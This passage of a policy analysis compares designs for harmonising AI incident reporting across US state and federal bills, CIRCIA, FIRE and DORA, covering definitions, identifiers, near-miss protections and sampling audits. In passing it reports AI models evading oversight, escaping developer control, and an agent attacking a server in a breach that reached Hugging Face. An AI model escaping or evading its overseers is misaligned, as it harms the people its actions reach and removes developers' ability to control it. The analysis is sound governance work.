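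An official who relies on calls has to know that there is something to ask about, and calls are a poor way to match records. If two authorities each hold 80 reports without shared numbers, there are 80 × 80 = 6,400 possible pairs to check for duplicates. Five such authorities form ten pairs, so there are 64,000 possible pairs of reports. Dates would rule out most of these, but a shared incident number would settle nearly all of them at once, and it would still work after the official who remembered the details had left. Having few reporters is a good reason to keep the form short.

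### Whether software can replace shared definitions

The second premise is weaker than it was a few years ago. Allmendinger and colleagues found that language models can now sort free text almost as a human coder would, so an authority could let companies describe incidents in their own words and have a model categorise them later. This objection largely succeeds for taxonomies.

Software can't recover facts that the reports leave out. It can't tell that "an internal research model" in one report is the model named "Kestrel" in another, and it can't restore near misses that a company never reported. Authorities therefore need shared reporting triggers and identifiers more than they need shared categories.

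Shared categories still have some value, because the reporter usually knows more than the reader. On 9 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency, changed its incident form to include terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that this should help CISA connect incidents that might otherwise look unrelated.

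### Convergence without a standard

Copied definitions stay the same only until someone amends one. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident without any standards body, which suggests that jurisdictions might converge unaided. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same term and most of the same wording while dropping the requirement of injury for stolen weights and for loss of control. Under the bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights that had hurt nobody, which California would not require it to report at all. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control under the bill if the models had used more than 10^26 operations, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" either. If the bill became law, "critical safety incident" would have two meanings, and anyone comparing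 federal and state totals would have to keep track of which definition each used.

Other federal proposals differ more. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers near misses, models that try to evade oversight, and dangerous capabilities, even unused ones, such as an ability to speed up cyberattacks. Its reporting deadline is seven days. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, allowed 15 days, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. But all three proposals would send reports to the Commerce Department or a body within it, as would a draft bill from Anthropic described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

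Companies also measure harm differently. Gomez and colleagues discuss two published measurements of psychological harm. OpenAI found that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic found "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions with Claude. One figure counts people and the other counts interactions, and the two conditions only partly overlap, so nobody can add or compare the results.

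The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would have to file these reports, also accepts this premise. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that organisations interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare.

A single federal law could end the divergence among states. As introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bar is meant to cover. But on 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, published an outline of a revision that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One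 AI Rulebook* (2026).

Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective. A state law with a wider trigger and a 15-day deadline would be stronger than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. The question will pass to the next Congress, since bills the current one does not enact lapse in early January.

### What harmonisation has achieved elsewhere

The fourth premise has two parts, and attempts to align other incident reports give mixed evidence on both. BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains that financial authorities had developed their approaches to incident reporting independently. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a common format, FIRE, in April 2025. FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange* (2025) lists 87 items, of which only 19 are essential in the first report, rising to 33 in an intermediate report and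 48 in the final one. The other 39 are optional. This structure would suit AI incidents, since a developer could report quickly without guessing at the cause. Regulation Tomorrow notes that organisations outside finance can also use the format.

Regulators may adopt all, some or none of FIRE (A&O Shearman, *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework*, 2025), which is its weakness as a common standard. GFMA (2024), a trade group for large financial firms, warned that its members would have to keep their old processes in some countries and build new ones in others.

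A common format saves developers work only if it replaces existing questions instead of adding to them. Suppose a developer reports an incident to five authorities, each with its own 20 questions, for a total of 100 answers. If all five replace 12 of their questions with a shared set of 12 that the developer answers once, the total falls to 12 + (5 × 8) = 52. If only two do so, it is 12 + (2 × 8) + (3 × 20) = 88. If all five keep their old forms and the developer must also answer the shared set, the total rises to 112.

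The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Congress passed in March 2022, shows how long mandatory reporting can be delayed. It requires companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the duty still does not apply because the government has not published the rule it depends on. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) lists missed dates in October 2025 and May 2026. CISA then missed a September target and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sees a risk of similar delay with the phrase "critical safety incident", because four years after CIRCIA passed, nobody had settled which incidents CIRCIA makes reportable.

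CIRCIA also shows how hard it is to remove overlaps between reporting rules once they exist. The law exempts a company that has already sent a "substantially similar" report to another federal agency, if that agency can share it with CISA. But *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) notes that the proposed rule named no existing requirement that would qualify. About 72,000 of the companies the rule would cover are defence contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon.

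The final CIRCIA rule may fit existing requirements better. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says that "a lot of attention" went into this, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Deciding which companies to cover is also easier for AI regulators than for CISA, which has to choose from all the companies in the country. CISA estimates that its rule will cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

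In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, where a company could file one report to meet its duties under several EU laws, including those on data protection and network security. The AI Act was apparently not among them. The service would spare companies some duplicate filing, but because each law would keep its own definition of a reportable event, the same report could be late under one law, early under another and unnecessary under a third.

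None of these three projects has yet shown that a common incident format improves the data. The best evidence that common formats improve data still comes from derivatives reporting, where the share of unpaired reports fell sharply, but only after a decade of repairs. The case that the cost would be bearable is stronger, provided that authorities agree on the format before each builds its own system.

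### Early warnings, gaming and secrecy

A standard can also change what companies choose to disclose. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad mandatory triggers may discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. If describing a near miss to other developers creates a duty to report it to a regulator, a company has a reason not to share it. The Forum would limit mandatory reports to precisely defined incidents and leave most near misses to voluntary channels, such as its own information-sharing agreement, which six developers signed in March 2025. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures.

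The mechanism is plausible, and aviation regulators have long worried about it. Yet the agreement was already in force when OpenAI saw models escaping in May 2026. Either OpenAI did not share this warning or sharing it did not prevent the July breach. Hugging Face, the victim, was not one of the six. Voluntary sharing helps developers, but it does not reliably reach the people their models might harm.

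Moran's bill instead makes near misses reportable but protects the reports. Courts could not admit them as evidence against the developer, and governments could not use them to bring an enforcement action, except for breaches of the reporting duty. A prosecutor could still rely on evidence obtained independently. These protections would make it safer for developers to be candid, but a state attorney general who wanted to sue over a breakout would have to build the case without the report, the most informative document.

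The bill also has the most usable definition of a near miss of any of these AI rules. A serious incident must have been reasonably likely, and something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's action or luck, must have prevented it. An agent's attack counts if it fails because the target's server happened to be offline, but not if a filter blocks it. This definition excludes most of the small errors developers catch every day, but it also gives them a reason to credit their safeguards whenever the cause is unclear.

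Precise triggers have a different weakness, which is that companies can stay just below them. California's thresholds for catastrophic risk leave a wide space underneath. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but reaches neither the casualty nor the damage threshold. They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which uses several smaller thresholds:

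- more than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients, affected;
- disruption for more than 24 hours;
- effects in at least two member states;
- a financial impact above €100,000.

A company can skew one estimate more easily than four. DORA also requires firms to add together incidents that have the same root cause, so a firm can't avoid the duty to report by dividing one large failure into ten small ones.

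Identifiers raise a secrecy problem because a code for an unreleased model reveals that the model exists. If codes were issued in sequence, a competitor who saw that a developer had registered model 47 would also know that there had been 46 others. Random codes hide the number of models, and only the regulator needs the list that connects codes to models. That list would still be a target for spies. Fein and colleagues report that participants at CISA's public meetings on CIRCIA raised the same concern about collecting details of companies' systems and unrepaired flaws in one place. The simplest protection is to collect less information. Matching two reports requires codes and dates but not a description of the model's architecture.

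### Fixing categories while AI changes

*Trust but Verify* describes the difficulty behind the fifth premise, which is that policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a federal proposal that would block state rules for that long.

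Some harms do not fit current AI rules, all of which treat an incident as an event with a date. The psychological harm that some chatbot users suffer, for example, has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call this a *standing condition*. A rule that always counted it as an incident would require constant reports, and one that never did would leave the authority uninformed about it. They suggest that developers measure the rate of harm continuously and report when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. If the normal rate were 0.07% of weekly users and the tolerance were 0.02 percentage points, a developer would report once the rate passed 0.09%.

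Mandatory reporting depends on common standards because a baseline is not useful until developers agree on what they are measuring. Collecting the data for a baseline also takes time, so waiting for the field to settle before adopting standards would delay measurements that might help it do so.

The objection applies to only some parts of a standard. The meaning of "loss of control" and the list of harms will probably change, but reports will still need a company, a date, a model version and a report number in ten years. Authorities could fix those fields now and keep categories in a numbered list that they revise, while preserving each company's original description so that analysts can reclassify old incidents. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) similarly separates laws, which set broad principles, from the technical standards and assessment procedures beneath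 them. A standards body can usually revise its work faster than a legislature can amend a law.

Writing a common definition into law risks making the wrong one hard to change. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below that threshold suggests that the department may need to lower it.

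### Comparing the designs

Five designs are available, and an authority can combine them.

| Design | Main benefit | What remains unsolved | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One legal definition | The same events are reportable everywhere | Companies read the same words differently | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| Small shared core with local additions | Basic facts are comparable | Triggers still differ | FIRE |
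| Central registry | Each thing has one official code | Everyone depends on one organisation | AI Incident Database |
| Federated numbering | Many bodies can issue unique codes | One thing may have two codes | GCVE |
| Power to audit and reclassify | Regulators can find missing or wrong reports | Events that nobody recorded stay hidden | Inspection powers in Moran's bill |

**A single legal definition** would be the most powerful of these but is the least likely to spread across borders. The EU is unlikely to drop fundamental rights from its definition to match California's, and California is unlikely to add them.

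A small shared core needs much less agreement. Each authority could keep its own reporting trigger if every report recorded which trigger the event met and whether the event caused harm. Analysts could then limit comparisons to the kinds of event that all the regimes cover. ETSI's record format could be a starting point if ETSI filled the gaps in the format's identifiers.

A registry of developers is practical because there are so few of them. The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large frontier developers, who would have to list every name under which they do business and update their entries each year. Entries for privately held companies would also list anyone who owns at least 5%. The registry would help officials see when two names belong to one company. The bill's reporting provisions do not require codes for models, runs or incidents, but they let the Commerce Department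 prescribe formats and demand further information, so it could add codes without a new law. Moran's bill does not require even the model's name, though it also lets the department ask for more information.

Federated numbering suits models and incidents better than a central registry does, because developers and several authorities need to issue codes quickly. Cross-references between the authorities' numbers would resolve most duplicates.

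**Audit powers** address companies' discretion over what to report, which no format can remove. Suppose a developer's internal log contains 1,000 suspicious events in a year, of which it reported 20. An auditor draws a random sample of 100 from the other 980 and finds that five met the trigger for reporting. The best estimate is that the developer failed to report 49 events (5% of 980), so it reported only 20 of about 69, or 29%. With a sample of this size, the 95% range is wide, at roughly 16 to 111 missed events, but the regulator would have the estimate of the reporting rate that it needed to compare Alder, Birch and Cedar.

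The federal bills provide only some of the powers needed to check and correct how companies classify incidents. The FRONTIER Act requires annual independent audits of whether a large developer followed its own safety framework, but these need not cover how the developer classified each event. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department inspect records, issue subpoenas and order corrective action. Neither bill's reporting provisions expressly let the regulator change an incident's category. That power would be most useful if the record kept both the company's original choice and the correction, because analysts could then measure how often each company's classifications needed changing, and in which direction.

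Combining a small core, federated numbers and sample audits would probably be the best value. Governments would not have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and a dozen developers could adopt the combination without the computer systems that made derivatives reporting expensive. However, the audits would depend on complete logs, and a developer that expected an audit might log less. The rule would therefore also have to specify which events a developer must record, including those it does not have to report.
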